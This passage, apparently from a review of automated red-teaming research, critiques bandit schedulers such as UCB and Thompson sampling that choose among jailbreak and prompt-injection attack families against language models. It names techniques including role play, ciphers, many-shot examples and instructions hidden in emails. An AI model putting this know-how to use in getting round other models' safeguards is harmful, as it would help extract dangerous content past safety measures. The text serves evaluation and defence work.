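where A\* is the number of arms in the best group and K is the number of other groups. To get γ, divide the width of the best group (the gap between its best and worst arms) by its distance from each other group, and average the results. If the best family's variants succeed between 40% and 60% of the time, and the best variant in every other family succeeds 30% of the time, the width is 20 points, the distance is 10, and γ is 2. Each inferior family then counts as three in the formula.

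Strong dominance fails in the example with A and B, because A's weak variants do worse than anything in B. Carlsson and colleagues report that their algorithm still did well in simulations that violated the assumption. But those simulations grouped the arms by the same number that determined each arm's success rate. Attack families group prompts by method, which may be a poor guide to how well the prompts work. *Fast Online Learning with Gaussian Prior-Driven Hierarchical Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (2026) still uses the assumption.

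Families also overlap. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known attacks down into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the rest add to the prompt, disguise its text or follow up on the target's first reply. The blocks combine into more than 100 million variants. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of risk, compared with 385 of 500 combinations chosen by experts. The experts kept to a few effective blocks, while the random combinations included many that made no difference or lowered the success rate.

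If the same block accounts for most of the success of two attack families, a scheduler that treats the families as separate arms wastes pulls estimating that block's effect twice.

What counts as a single arm is partly up to the tester. One of the seven arms in RedTWIZ combines ten attack styles, including slang, role play and hypothetical questions. Red-Bandit, the tool by Ziakas and colleagues, has a separate arm for each of the same ten styles.

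Attack families also differ in how many calls they make to the target. A single prompt takes one call, while gradual escalation may take five. If the single prompt succeeds 30% of the time and the escalation 70%, the ordinary reward is higher for escalation, but the single prompt yields about twice as many successes per call. A tester could divide the reward by the number of calls, much as Nikolić and Jain rewarded their fuzzing scheduler for new coverage per unit of time. None of the three tools does this. RedTWIZ gives every family a five-turn conversation, which at least equalizes the calls to the target, and Shukla and colleagues leave unequal resource use to future work.

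### RedTWIZ: seven families and three targets

Horal and colleagues built RedTWIZ for an Amazon competition in which teams tried to get harmful code or explanations out of AI coding assistants. The rules allowed a practice stage before the scored one, and the scheduler follows the same structure. It first runs 200 conversations in round robin, about 28 per family, then uses the results to allocate another 200.

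To choose an algorithm, the team simulated this on three general-purpose models. They set ε to 0.3 for epsilon-greedy and c to 2 for UCB, and started Thompson sampling from the flat distribution. The table shows the success rates in the second 200 conversations, according to the team's own judges.

| Scheduler | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
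| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

The results on Claude support Horal and colleagues' statement that all the adaptive methods "significantly outperformed" round robin, but the results on Llama do not. With 200 conversations per scheduler, the 7-point gap between round robin and epsilon-greedy on Llama has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 15 points. It would take about 480 conversations per scheduler to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

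The gap on Llama may also be smaller than reported. The paper gives a total of 156 successes for round robin, but its breakdown by family adds up to 164. If the breakdown is right, round robin succeeded 82% of the time, and the best scheduler improved on it by only 3 percentage points.

On Nova Pro, UCB's gain of 7.5 points is the only one larger than sampling error would easily explain, and only slightly. On Claude, Thompson sampling gained 41.5 points, with an interval from about 33 to 50. The team reports one run per scheduler on each model, so these intervals don't account for luck in the practice stage.

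The difference between the models comes from how much success rates vary across attack families. Round robin's success rate is the average across families. No scheduler can do better in the long run than always choosing the best family, so the most it can gain over round robin is the best family's rate minus the average. On Llama, six of the seven families succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time under round robin, so always choosing the best one would have gained only about 11 points. On Claude, one family succeeded more than 70% of the time while the average was 29%, so the possible gain was over 40 points.

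That average of 29% is oddly low. When Horal and his co-authors tested each family separately on Claude, the success rates averaged about 44%. The same calculation gives 78% for Llama and 77% for Nova Pro, close to their round-robin results. The paper doesn't explain why Claude is different. If 44% is the fairer baseline, Thompson sampling's gain on Claude falls to about 26 points, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

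Epsilon-greedy did worse than the other two schedulers on Claude because its exploration rate, ε, was set to 0.3. If 70% of pulls go to a family that succeeds 72% of the time and the rest go to families with an average success rate, the expected success rate is 59%, close to the 57% observed.

A scheduler can also gain little when a target resists every family. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no combination of building blocks that succeeded more than 75% of the time in any area of risk on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose the blocks. If every family succeeds less than 1% of the time on such a model, the best one beats the average by less than one percentage point.

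### The families that Thompson sampling dropped

The schedulers had similar success rates on Llama and Nova Pro, though they divided their conversations among the attack families very differently. The table shows how many of the 200 scheduled conversations went to the family each scheduler used most, and how many of the seven families it didn't try in that stage.

| Target | Scheduler | Conversations with the favorite family | Families not tried |
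|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UCB | 57 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Thompson sampling | 121 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | UCB | 136 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Thompson sampling | 198 | 5 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | UCB | 53 | 0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Thompson sampling | 159 | 4 |

Thompson sampling skipped two families on Llama, one of which had succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations under round robin, about as good as the family it used most. Skipping them made almost no difference to its results because several families were nearly equal, but the choice was based only on their practice results.

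Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because its success rate was similar and it kept using more of the families. They worried that a scheduler that settled on one or two families would overfit to a short-lived weakness. The choice is reasonable for a tester who wants to know about more than the easiest attack, but it depends heavily on c. After 28 practice conversations with each family, c = 2 gives every family a bonus of about 0.86, which is larger than any difference between their success rates on Llama. Even so, UCB ignored three families on Claude.

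In the competition's second round, RedTWIZ used UCB against five unnamed models, with 200 conversations for each. The allocations differed a lot between models, and the success rates ranged from 15.5% to 66%. The average was 35%, up from 28% in the first round, when RedTWIZ had no scheduler. But the team had also increased the number of attack families from four to seven, so the improvement could have come from either change.

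UCB also made at least one choice that looks poor in hindsight. Against one model, it gave 111 conversations to a family that succeeded 25% of the time and 69 to one that succeeded 43.5% of the time. These success rates come from the organizers' scores, while the scheduler learned from the team's own judges, so disagreement between the two may explain the choice.

### A second scheduler for harm categories

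RedTWIZ also chooses what harmful thing to ask for. Five of the seven families work with any of ten categories, such as ransomware or phishing, and a second scheduler picks the category after UCB picks the family. The second scheduler learns separately for each family, so it has 50 combinations to learn about.

On Llama, epsilon-greedy had the highest success rate at this second level (87.5%), followed by Thompson sampling (86.5%), UCB (85%) and round robin (84%). Horal and colleagues therefore adopted epsilon-greedy. If each figure comes from 200 conversations, as in the other simulations, the 3.5-point gap between epsilon-greedy and round robin is about what chance alone would produce.

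The budget was also very small. The percentages in the paper imply that only about 125 to 150 conversations in each run had a category, or around three per combination. UCB spread them almost evenly, as it should with so little evidence. Epsilon-greedy gave 24% of its conversations to computer worms, and Thompson sampling gave 27% to ransomware. These two schedulers favored different categories against the same target, probably because of noise or because the categories are about equally effective.

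### Red-Bandit: one attempt or ten

Ziakas and colleagues trained ten small add-ons for a 7-billion-parameter language model, one for each attack style. The training rewarded prompts that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, without involving the target. During a test, the scheduler chooses which add-on writes the next prompt.

The main test used about 104 harmful instructions, the one-fifth of a standard list that the team had set aside. The team counted an instruction as a success if at least one attempt got past the target, with either one or ten attempts allowed. The competing method in the table, the strongest the team compared on GPT-4o, learns its prompts in advance on another model and doesn't adapt to the target.

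| Method on GPT-4o | Success within one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Red-Bandit with UCB | 29.8% | 93.3% |
| Red-Bandit with epsilon-greedy | 36.6% | 85.6% |
| Strongest rival | 48.2% | 82.4% |

With one attempt per instruction, the scheduler gets only about 104 pulls for ten arms. UCB uses most of them to explore, and both versions of Red-Bandit lose to the rival. With ten attempts per instruction, the scheduler gets up to ten times as many pulls, and both versions beat the rival.

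The second measure favors variety, though, whether or not the scheduler learns anything. If each of the rival's attempts had an independent 48.2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 99.9% of the instructions. The actual figure is 82.4%, so its attempts on the same instruction must tend to fail together. Changing the style of the prompt is an obvious way to avoid that, and a tool with ten styles and ten attempts could try each style once without a scheduler.

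UCB came fairly close to doing this. On GPT-4o it gave 24% of its pulls to historical scenarios and between 7% and 10% to each of the other nine styles. To measure how much the scheduler contributed to the 93.3%, Ziakas and his co-authors would have needed to run the same ten add-ons with the style picked uniformly at random each time. They didn't do this on GPT-4o, or with ten attempts on any model.

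They did run this control on Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt, using epsilon-greedy as the scheduler:

| | Uniform choice | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Without style training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With style training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The comparison isolates the scheduler's effect for this one target. The scheduler added 12.4 points without training, but only 2.9 points, or three instructions out of about 104, in the complete tool. Training added 17.3 points when styles were chosen uniformly. The paper concludes that both parts "contribute substantially to overall performance", but for the complete tool the evidence supports this only for training. Training may have brought the weak styles closer to the strong ones, which would reduce the benefit of choosing between them.

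UCB beat epsilon-greedy on GPT-4o with ten attempts, but on a second benchmark, also with ten attempts, epsilon-greedy did better on five of six open-weight models.

Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the scheduler's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses. But UCB and epsilon-greedy chose the same style most often on only one of the four models for which the paper lists their top styles. On GPT-3.5, UCB used historical scenarios most often, in 35% of its pulls, while epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71% of its pulls and historical scenarios in only 6%. A tester who ran only one of the algorithms could have misdiagnosed the model without realizing it.

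### Seventy known attacks and fifteen models

Shukla and colleagues ran a much larger trial in June 2026, with 70 known attacks as arms and 15 open-weight models of 270 million to 120 billion parameters as targets. Each algorithm first explored by trying one attack on each of 9,036 harmful requests, and the team then measured its success on 1,239 new requests.

Compared with uniform choice, Thompson sampling raised the average success rate by about 37 percentage points and EXP3 by about 27. (The paper reports these gains as 37% and 27%, but its other averages fit percentage points better.) On that reading, uniform choice succeeded about 47% of the time, barely more than the 44% for plain requests with no attack. Some of the 70 attacks did much worse than the plain requests, and the weakest succeeded only 5% of the time on average, so much of the gain comes from dropping bad arms.

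The rest comes from matching the attack to the target, since an attack that is weak on average can still be strong against a particular model. The attack with the best average across all the models succeeded 73% of the time, but only 6% of the time on one 20-billion-parameter model. Thompson sampling found other attacks that worked on that model and reached 49%. When the team removed the 60 best attacks, leaving the ten worst, several of the algorithms still reached about 50%, while uniform choice fell to about 20%.

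Some of the algorithms also took the request into account. They turned each combination of request and attack into a short list of numbers representing its meaning, and used it to predict whether the attack would work. This didn't help, though in principle it should have, because the scheduler could choose one attack for a question about medicine and another for a question about finance. When the test requests came from a subject area that the algorithm hadn't seen during exploration, the average success rates, shown in the table, were within about 6 points of the main results for every algorithm.

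| Algorithm | Takes the request into account | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | No | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | No | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | Yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | Yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | Yes | 47.2% |

LinearCB did no better than uniform choice. Shukla and colleagues say they don't know why, but suspect an interaction between the numbers that represent the requests and the prediction method. It may also be that the best attack on a given model is the best for nearly every request, so information about the request only adds noise. Thompson sampling's results leave little room for improvement. A reference algorithm that saw the results of all 70 attacks on every request, which meant running 70 times as many attacks, reached 86.2%.

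As in fuzzing, EXP3's protection against an adversary didn't help. With 70 arms, most of its random pulls go to attacks that are far from the best.

### What the exploration costs

The gains over uniform choice don't account for the calls used for exploration. Each algorithm made more than seven times as many calls to the target before the test as during it. The team also ran a version with no exploration set, in which the algorithms had to learn during the 1,239 test requests. That left about 18 pulls per attack, and success rates fell significantly for the algorithms that receive only one result at a time. A tester with 70 attacks and a thousand calls should expect results closer to those of this version.

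Exploring on a smaller model takes less compute. EXP3 learned on a 12-billion-parameter model and then succeeded 87% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. Exploring on the larger model itself raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points.

A simpler method might also have worked with the same exploration budget, in which a tester tries all 70 attacks on 129 requests and then uses whichever did best. Shukla and colleagues reject this method because an unlucky order of requests can lead to a poor choice. For one model, they found an order that led the method to pick an attack that succeeded only 5.1% of the time in the test, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%.

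But they searched for that order, and a tester can avoid the problem by shuffling the requests. With 129 requests in random order, the standard error of each attack's success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, which should be precise enough to find an attack close to the best. The paper gives no result for this version. It would have been a more demanding comparison than uniform choice, which ignores earlier results.

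Extra attempts also make the scheduler matter less. When the team allowed five different attacks on each request, the best average success rate rose to 97%, and the advantage over uniform choice was smaller than with one attack. This supports the suspicion that Red-Bandit's results with ten attempts come largely from the variety of attacks.

Finally, Shukla and colleagues did not update the target models during this trial and always took the most likely output, so the same prompt always got the same reply. These conditions are ideal for Thompson sampling, but a commercial service may be less stable. When the team applied what EXP3 had learned on Llama 3.1 8B to Grok, the attacks succeeded 21% of the time, and the success rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

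## Large and growing sets of attacks, and attackers that choose for themselves

Shukla and colleagues had enough calls to try each of their 70 attacks on more than a hundred requests. A tool that assembles attacks from parts has far too many attacks to test each one that often. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 short descriptions of tactics, which an earlier project, WildTeaming, collected. Combining each request with one tactic gives 672 million combinations, and using two tactics gives more than 8 trillion.

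### Sharing evidence between similar attacks

With 10,000 attacks per campaign, UCB1 would need about 67,000 campaigns just to try each of the 672 million pairs once. Thompson sampling also fails, because each untried pair has a flat distribution, and among millions of random draws some always land very close to 1. The scheduler therefore keeps picking untried pairs at random and hardly ever returns to one that worked.

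A contextual bandit avoids this by predicting an arm's reward from a description of the arm. For text, the description is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. If several requests for false medical advice succeed, the bandit also predicts a higher success rate for similar requests that the tool has never tried.

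In the trial by Shukla and colleagues, algorithms that used such descriptions did worse than plain Thompson sampling. But that trial had only 70 arms, so the success counts were already fairly precise. When there are 672 million arms, predictions are the only evidence about nearly all of them.

Scoring all the pairs before each attack would still take too long, so Zymet and colleagues score only a random sample, an idea they borrow from research on many-armed bandits. A sample of 500 pairs has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of the best 1%. They found no benefit from raising the sample to 1,000 or 1,500.

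### How Adaptive Instruction Composition works

The scheduler works as follows when each attack uses one tactic:

1. Convert every request and every tactic into an embedding of 768 numbers, and compress each embedding to 10. A pair then has 20 numbers.
2. Draw 500 random pairs.
3. Use a small neural network, with 2,201 adjustable weights, to predict how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is.
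4. Draw a random score for each pair from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and pick the pair with the highest score.
5. Give the pair to an attacker model, which writes the prompt. Send the prompt to the target, and have a judge score the reply as 1 or 0.
6. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce its squared error on all the results so far.
7. If the attack succeeded, block that exact pair from future rounds.

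Steps 3, 4 and 6 are an algorithm called Neural Thompson Sampling. In the simplified form that Zymet and colleagues use, the variance for a pair x is

σ²(x) = λ · Σ g_j(x)² / U_j

Here g_j(x) measures how strongly the prediction for x depends on weight j. U_j starts at λ and grows by g_j(x)² each time the scheduler picks a pair x. Predictions for similar pairs depend on the same weights, so trying one pair also reduces the uncertainty about others like it.

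The scheduler stops exploring sooner when the constant λ is smaller. Suppose a prediction depends on only one weight, with g² = 1. The variance starts at 1 for any λ. After ten picks of similar pairs, it falls to λ/(λ + 10), which is about 0.09 with λ = 1 and 0.001 with λ = 0.01. Zymet and colleagues tested an exploratory setting with λ = 1 and an exploitative one with λ = 0.01 (0.1 on Mistral 7B).

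They ran 10,000 trials per target with each setting and compared the results with WildTeaming's method of combining requests and tactics at random. Each cell in the table gives the number of successful attacks and the number of distinct requests those attacks used.

| Target | Random choice | Exploratory setting | Exploitative setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 from 2,408 | 3,626 from 3,021 | 5,673 from 2,613 |
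| Llama 3 70B | 876 from 864 | 1,552 from 1,321 | 4,500 from 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 from 1,763 | 2,465 from 2,240 | 5,579 from 1,900 |

On Llama 3 70B, the exploitative setting had five times as many successes as random choice, but they came from only 22% more requests. Blocking a successful pair doesn't stop the scheduler from trying the same request with another tactic, and it reused each successful request about four times. The exploratory setting had about a third as many successes but covered more requests, so it is the better choice for a tester who counts distinct failures.

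The exploitative setting also concentrated on certain subjects, especially medicine and health. On Mistral 7B, the average similarity between successful requests rose from 0.15 early in the run to 0.33 at the end, where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. The tactics stayed varied.

Using three tactics per attack increased variety more than extra exploration did. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced the exploitative setting's successes by a third, to 3,711, but raised the number of distinct requests from 1,900 to 2,725.

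The choice of bandit algorithm made little difference. In a test on Mistral 7B, the final success rate was about 78% with Thompson sampling and 75% with UCB. The embedding mattered more. The scheduler learned faster with one trained to place similar sentences close together. AFL-Hier, the fuzzer that sorts its seeds into a tree, likewise benefited more from how it grouped its options than from UCB's exploration bonus. Zymet and colleagues don't report a version that always picks the highest prediction, so it is unclear how much exploration helps.

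### Transfer, and what older targets can show

A network that has learned on one target is also useful on another. After training on Mistral 7B, the exploitative scheduler succeeded in 25.4% of 5,000 trials on Llama 3 70B without further learning, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% for a scheduler that learned on Llama itself. When trained on Llama and tested on Mistral, it succeeded in 55.5% of trials, close to the 56.7% for a scheduler that learned on Mistral.

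These comparisons make transfer look slightly better than it is, because the averages for schedulers that learned on the target include their early, untrained attempts. This probably explains why the exploratory setting succeeded more often on Llama after training on Mistral (18.4%) than when it learned on Llama (15.5%).

Zymet and colleagues also report a 93.4% success rate for Llama 3 70B on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful behaviors, compared with 67.2% for the best competing method. But they allowed up to 150 attempts per behavior. An attack with an independent 2% chance of success on each attempt would work at least once in 150 attempts 95% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about how well the scheduler chooses.

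The more serious limitation is that all three targets are older open-weight models, from 2023 and 2024, and random pairs succeeded against them 9% to 25% of the time. If only one random pair in a thousand worked, 10,000 random trials would give the network about ten successes to learn from. Zymet and colleagues suggest training on an easier target first, which their transfer results support, but they didn't try this on a model that resists nearly everything. Each run also took 70 to 120 GPU hours.

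### GPTFuzzer and the growing pool of templates

The set of attacks can also grow during a campaign, as a fuzzer's queue of seeds does. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) copies this design from AFL. Its seeds are jailbreak templates with a blank for any harmful request. The tool picks a template, has a language model rewrite it, fills in the blank and sends the result to the target. If the judge records a success, the new template joins the pool.

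Without coverage, though, GPTFuzzer cannot measure partial progress, so it discards every template that fails. Its pool grows only from successes, which makes one early success very influential.

Yu and colleagues found that UCB was often more efficient than random choice or round robin, but warned that it could keep returning to one successful template and its descendants. They replaced it with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the templates as a family tree and chooses a path through it.

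GPTFuzzer succeeded more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama 2, but those targets are long out of date. Most later tools choose attacks differently. WildTeaming went back to choosing at random, from a much larger set of attacks, while others used a language model to choose.

### The case for leaving the choice to the attacker

A person who tests a model by hand reads the refusal, guesses what caused it and tries something else, without using UCB. A capable language model can do the same, and it can invent an attack that isn't on any existing list. A scheduler learns from a single number per attack and can only choose among the arms it has. On this view, a separate scheduler is unnecessary and may even get in the way.

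In *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one agent searches recent research papers for new attacks, writes code for them and tests them before adding them to a library. The library started with four attacks, and the agent added eight. A second agent chooses attacks from the library, using a memory of similar past cases and of each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, and gives a written reason for each choice.

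The tool succeeded on 69% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, compared with 43% without the memory and 12% with random selection. The memory holds the same success rates and counts that a bandit uses, so the 26-point drop from removing it shows the value of keeping records, whether a bandit or a language model chooses the attacks. The gap between 43% and 12% is better evidence of the language model's judgment.

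But random selection is a weak baseline. PAIR, one of the attacks in the library, succeeded 53% of the time on its own, and two others reached 37% and 39%. Random selection may have done badly because the tool applies several attacks to the same prompt, and some attacks interfere with each other. A scheduler that simply learned to use PAIR would have beaten the language model without memory. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a bandit. Their agent was Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model, and a current model may choose attacks better.

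*AutoRISE* goes further and lets a coding agent rewrite the whole attack program. The agent makes a change, runs the program for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. Success rate makes up 60% of the score, and variety, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of targets make up 10% each.

An experiment on GPT-4.1 compared three levels of freedom, each over 30 rounds. The table shows the average success rate from round 18 onwards and the best single round.

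| What the agent may change | Late average | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, such as the weight of each technique | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers, and add new techniques | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

The first row is the closest to pure scheduling. Once the agent had shifted the weights to the few techniques that worked, it could not improve further. But it adjusted the weights only once per round, whereas a bandit can update after every attack, so the result may understate what a good scheduler would achieve. The experiment also had only one target and one run at each level.

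In a separate run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the nine original techniques leveled off at a success rate of 1% to 2%. The agent then added two new ones, a cipher and a long series of harmless examples placed before the request, which together accounted for 97% of the successful attacks. Inventing attacks therefore matters more than choosing among old ones against a well-defended target, since no scheduler restricted to the original nine could have done much better than 2%.

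### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained for this purpose. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it against defender models that were learning at the same time. This took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its main models. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the target reads, such as an email or a web page. It can test an attack on the target, read the result and revise the attack. On scenarios from a public competition, it found more successful attacks than the human contestants.

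In one experiment, GPT-Red also acted as the scheduler. It was given ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and chose which to attempt next, carrying over what it had learned. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. Because both models chose their own order, the result shows that GPT-Red is a better attacker but not that it allocates its effort well. Allocation could be tested by giving GPT-Red the same tasks in an order chosen by a bandit, or in rotation, and comparing the results.

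A strong attacker may not explore the full range of attacks by itself. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and that it has had less training on multi-turn conversations and requests for prohibited content.

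Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA had a similar problem in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). Training raised their small attacker's success rate on familiar goals from 34% to 85%, but its successful attacks became slightly less varied. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse.

### A direct comparison, with a weak chooser

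*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares Thompson sampling with a language model's choices on the same 30 known attacks. For each of 100 harmful requests, GPT-4o ranked the attacks from most to least promising, based on descriptions of the attacks and the target. Thompson sampling did not use the descriptions and instead learned from the results of earlier requests. A third method combined GPT-4o's ranking with those results. Each method had up to five attempts per request.

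The table shows success rates without any data from earlier campaigns, within one attempt and within five.

| Target | Random order | GPT-4o ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% / 83% | 47% / 96% | 78% / 96% | 47% / 97% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18% / 62%* / 74% | 34% / 82% | 47% / 80% | 50% / 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% / 19% | 20% / 55% | 40% / 64% | 32% / 61% |

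\* Success within three attempts.

On the first attempt, Thompson sampling beat GPT-4o's ranking on all three targets. Its 20-point lead on GPT-5.2 is too large to attribute to chance, but with only 100 requests, the 9-point gap within five attempts could be due to chance. Thompson sampling also needed far fewer tokens. The ranking used nearly 12,000 per request, several times as many as the attacks themselves, although about 90% of them came from the provider's cache.

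The combined method did worse than Thompson sampling on GPT-5.2, probably because of how it scores attacks. Each attack gets between 1 and 30 points for its place in GPT-4o's ranking, plus the logarithm of (1 + successes)/(1 + failures). An attack that has failed 20 times without a success loses only about 3 points, or about three places, so GPT-4o's ranking still determines most of the order.

The result changes when the methods start with success rates from an earlier set of requests. On GPT-5.2, the ranking then succeeded 79% of the time within five attempts, compared with 77.6% for Thompson sampling. Adding a filter called LlamaGuard to the target made the old success rates misleading. Choosing attacks by those rates alone succeeded 19% of the time, Thompson sampling 25.4%, the ranking 28% and the combined method 34.6%. Some of the ranking's advantage may come from an instruction to vary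 the attacks near the top of the list, and a tester could build the same variation into a scheduler.

This comparison doesn't settle the argument, because GPT-4o is an old model, couldn't invent attacks, and saw no results from the current campaign when it ranked the attacks on its own. The studies of AutoRedTeamer, *AutoRISE* and GPT-Red test much more capable designs but include no bandit. A fair test would give a current attacker model and a bandit the same attacks, budget and results, and none of these studies does that.

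### What an explicit scheduler adds

Even if a capable attacker model finds more failures, a tester may need to know how likely it was to choose each attack, in order to correct for uneven sampling when estimating success rates. EXP3 and epsilon-greedy calculate these probabilities before each choice, and repeating Thompson sampling's random draws gives a close estimate of them. To estimate them for an attacker model, the tester would have to return it to the same point many times and count its choices.

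A scheduler can also guarantee each attack family a minimum number of trials, but only if the tester adds that rule. In the simulation by Horal and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, Thompson sampling stopped trying two of the seven families after the round-robin practice stage. If a family fails in all of 50 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 6%. If the attacker never tried the family, the tester has no evidence about its success rate. The guarantee covers only families on the list, however, and *AutoRISE* found its best attacks on GPT-5.4 outside the original list.

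The third benefit is that another tester can check every choice by recomputing it from the scheduler's rule, its random seed and the judge's verdicts. AutoRedTeamer's written reasons and the *AutoRISE* agent's research notes are easier to read, but nobody can reproduce the decisions from them.

A tester can get these benefits while still using a capable attacker. The NVIDIA model takes its goal and its method of disguise as inputs, and Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red follows high-level guidance on strategy. A scheduler could therefore assign the attack family and let the attacker write the attack, with part of the budget reserved for attacks that the attacker chooses itself.

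## What to reward: successful attacks, new failures or the worst failure

The tester has to decide what counts as a good result, whether a bandit or a language model chooses the attacks. In most of the red-teaming trials described so far, the reward for each pull was 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for anything else, so the hundredth success with the same trick counted as much as the first. This reward suits some testing purposes, but others need a different one.

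| Reward | What a pull earns | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | 1 for every harmful reply | Collecting examples for retraining |
| First success on a behavior | 1 for the first harmful reply to each request on a list | Reporting how much of the list the target resists |
| New failure | 1 for a harmful reply of a kind not seen before | Finding problems to fix before release |
| Worst failure | Any rise in the highest severity found so far | Judging how much damage is possible |
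| Any of these per unit of cost | The reward relative to calls, tokens or money | Comparing families that differ in price |

### Five attacks, four totals

Suppose a judge grades severity from 0 to 10, and five attacks have the results below. In failure P, the target complies with a harmful request because the request is set in fiction. In failure Q, it complies only after several turns of conversation.

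| Attack | Request | Reply | Severity | Any success | First on behavior | New failure | Rise in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | First | Failure P | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | First | Failure P | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Second | Failure P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Second | Failure Q | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

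Attack 4 matters to a tester working through a list of requests, but a developer who already knows about P learns little from it. Attack 5 adds nothing to the list, but it is the most important result of the campaign. In a long campaign the totals can differ much more, as they did for the exploitative scheduler of Zymet and colleagues.

Rewarding only the first success on each behavior also means that the best arm can change during the campaign. Suppose family A works on 80 of 100 behaviors, and family B works on 40, including the 20 on which A fails. A is the better arm at first, but once it has succeeded on all 80, every new success has to come from B. A scheduler that relies on A's average over the whole campaign will be slow to switch.

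When attacks use different numbers of calls, the tester should divide each family's total reward by its total number of calls. Dividing each pull's reward by its own number of calls and then averaging the results can favor the wrong arm. Suppose conversations from one family either succeed on the first turn, which happens 10% of the time, or fail after five turns. A single-prompt family succeeds 5% of the time. Averaged pull by pull, the conversations earn 0.10 per call and the single prompts 0.05. But 460 calls would produce about 10 successes from 100 conversations, or 23 from 460 single prompts.

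### Searching for the worst failure

A developer who is deciding whether to release a model may care less about many mild failures than about one catastrophic one. The score for the whole campaign is then the highest severity it found. Bandit researchers call this the extreme bandit or max-k-armed bandit problem. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper first published in 2014, give the example of finding a hacked computer on a network by looking for the one that makes the most outgoing connections at once. They measure a scheduler by its extreme regret over n pulls:

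(highest expected maximum of n pulls from any single arm) − (expected maximum of the scheduler's n pulls)

Ordinary schedulers are poor at finding the worst failure because they favor the attacks with the highest average severity. Suppose 60% of attacks from family A get a reply of severity 4, 2% of attacks from family B get a reply of severity 9, and all other attacks fail and score 0. The average severities are 2.4 for A and 0.18 for B, so UCB or Thompson sampling would soon choose B only rarely. Yet 100 attacks from B have an 87% chance of producing at least one reply of severity 9, so their expected maximum is 7.8, while the maximum from A is 4 however many attacks are run.

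With only 20 pulls, though, A is the better arm, with an expected maximum of 4.0 compared with 3.0 for B. B overtakes it at 30 pulls. A tester with 20 pulls can do better than either arm alone by giving 5 to A and 15 to B, for an expected maximum of 5.3. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, point out that the best arm can depend on the budget and that a mixture of arms can beat it. Neither can happen in an ordinary bandit.

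They also prove that any scheduler with K arms will, on some reward distributions, repeatedly need about K times as many pulls as the best single arm to do equally well. Round robin never needs more than that, because it gives every arm one pull in K. So without assumptions about the rewards, no scheduler can have a better guarantee than round robin on this measure.

Carpentier and Valko assume that rewards have heavy tails, so that the chance of a reward above x falls roughly like C·x^(−α). A smaller α makes extreme rewards more common. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates C and α for each arm. It uses them to estimate the arm's expected maximum reward over n pulls, which is about (nC)^(1/α)·Γ(1 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, and pulls the arm with the highest upper estimate. Counts of network connections may have heavy tails, but severity grades can't because they stop at 10.

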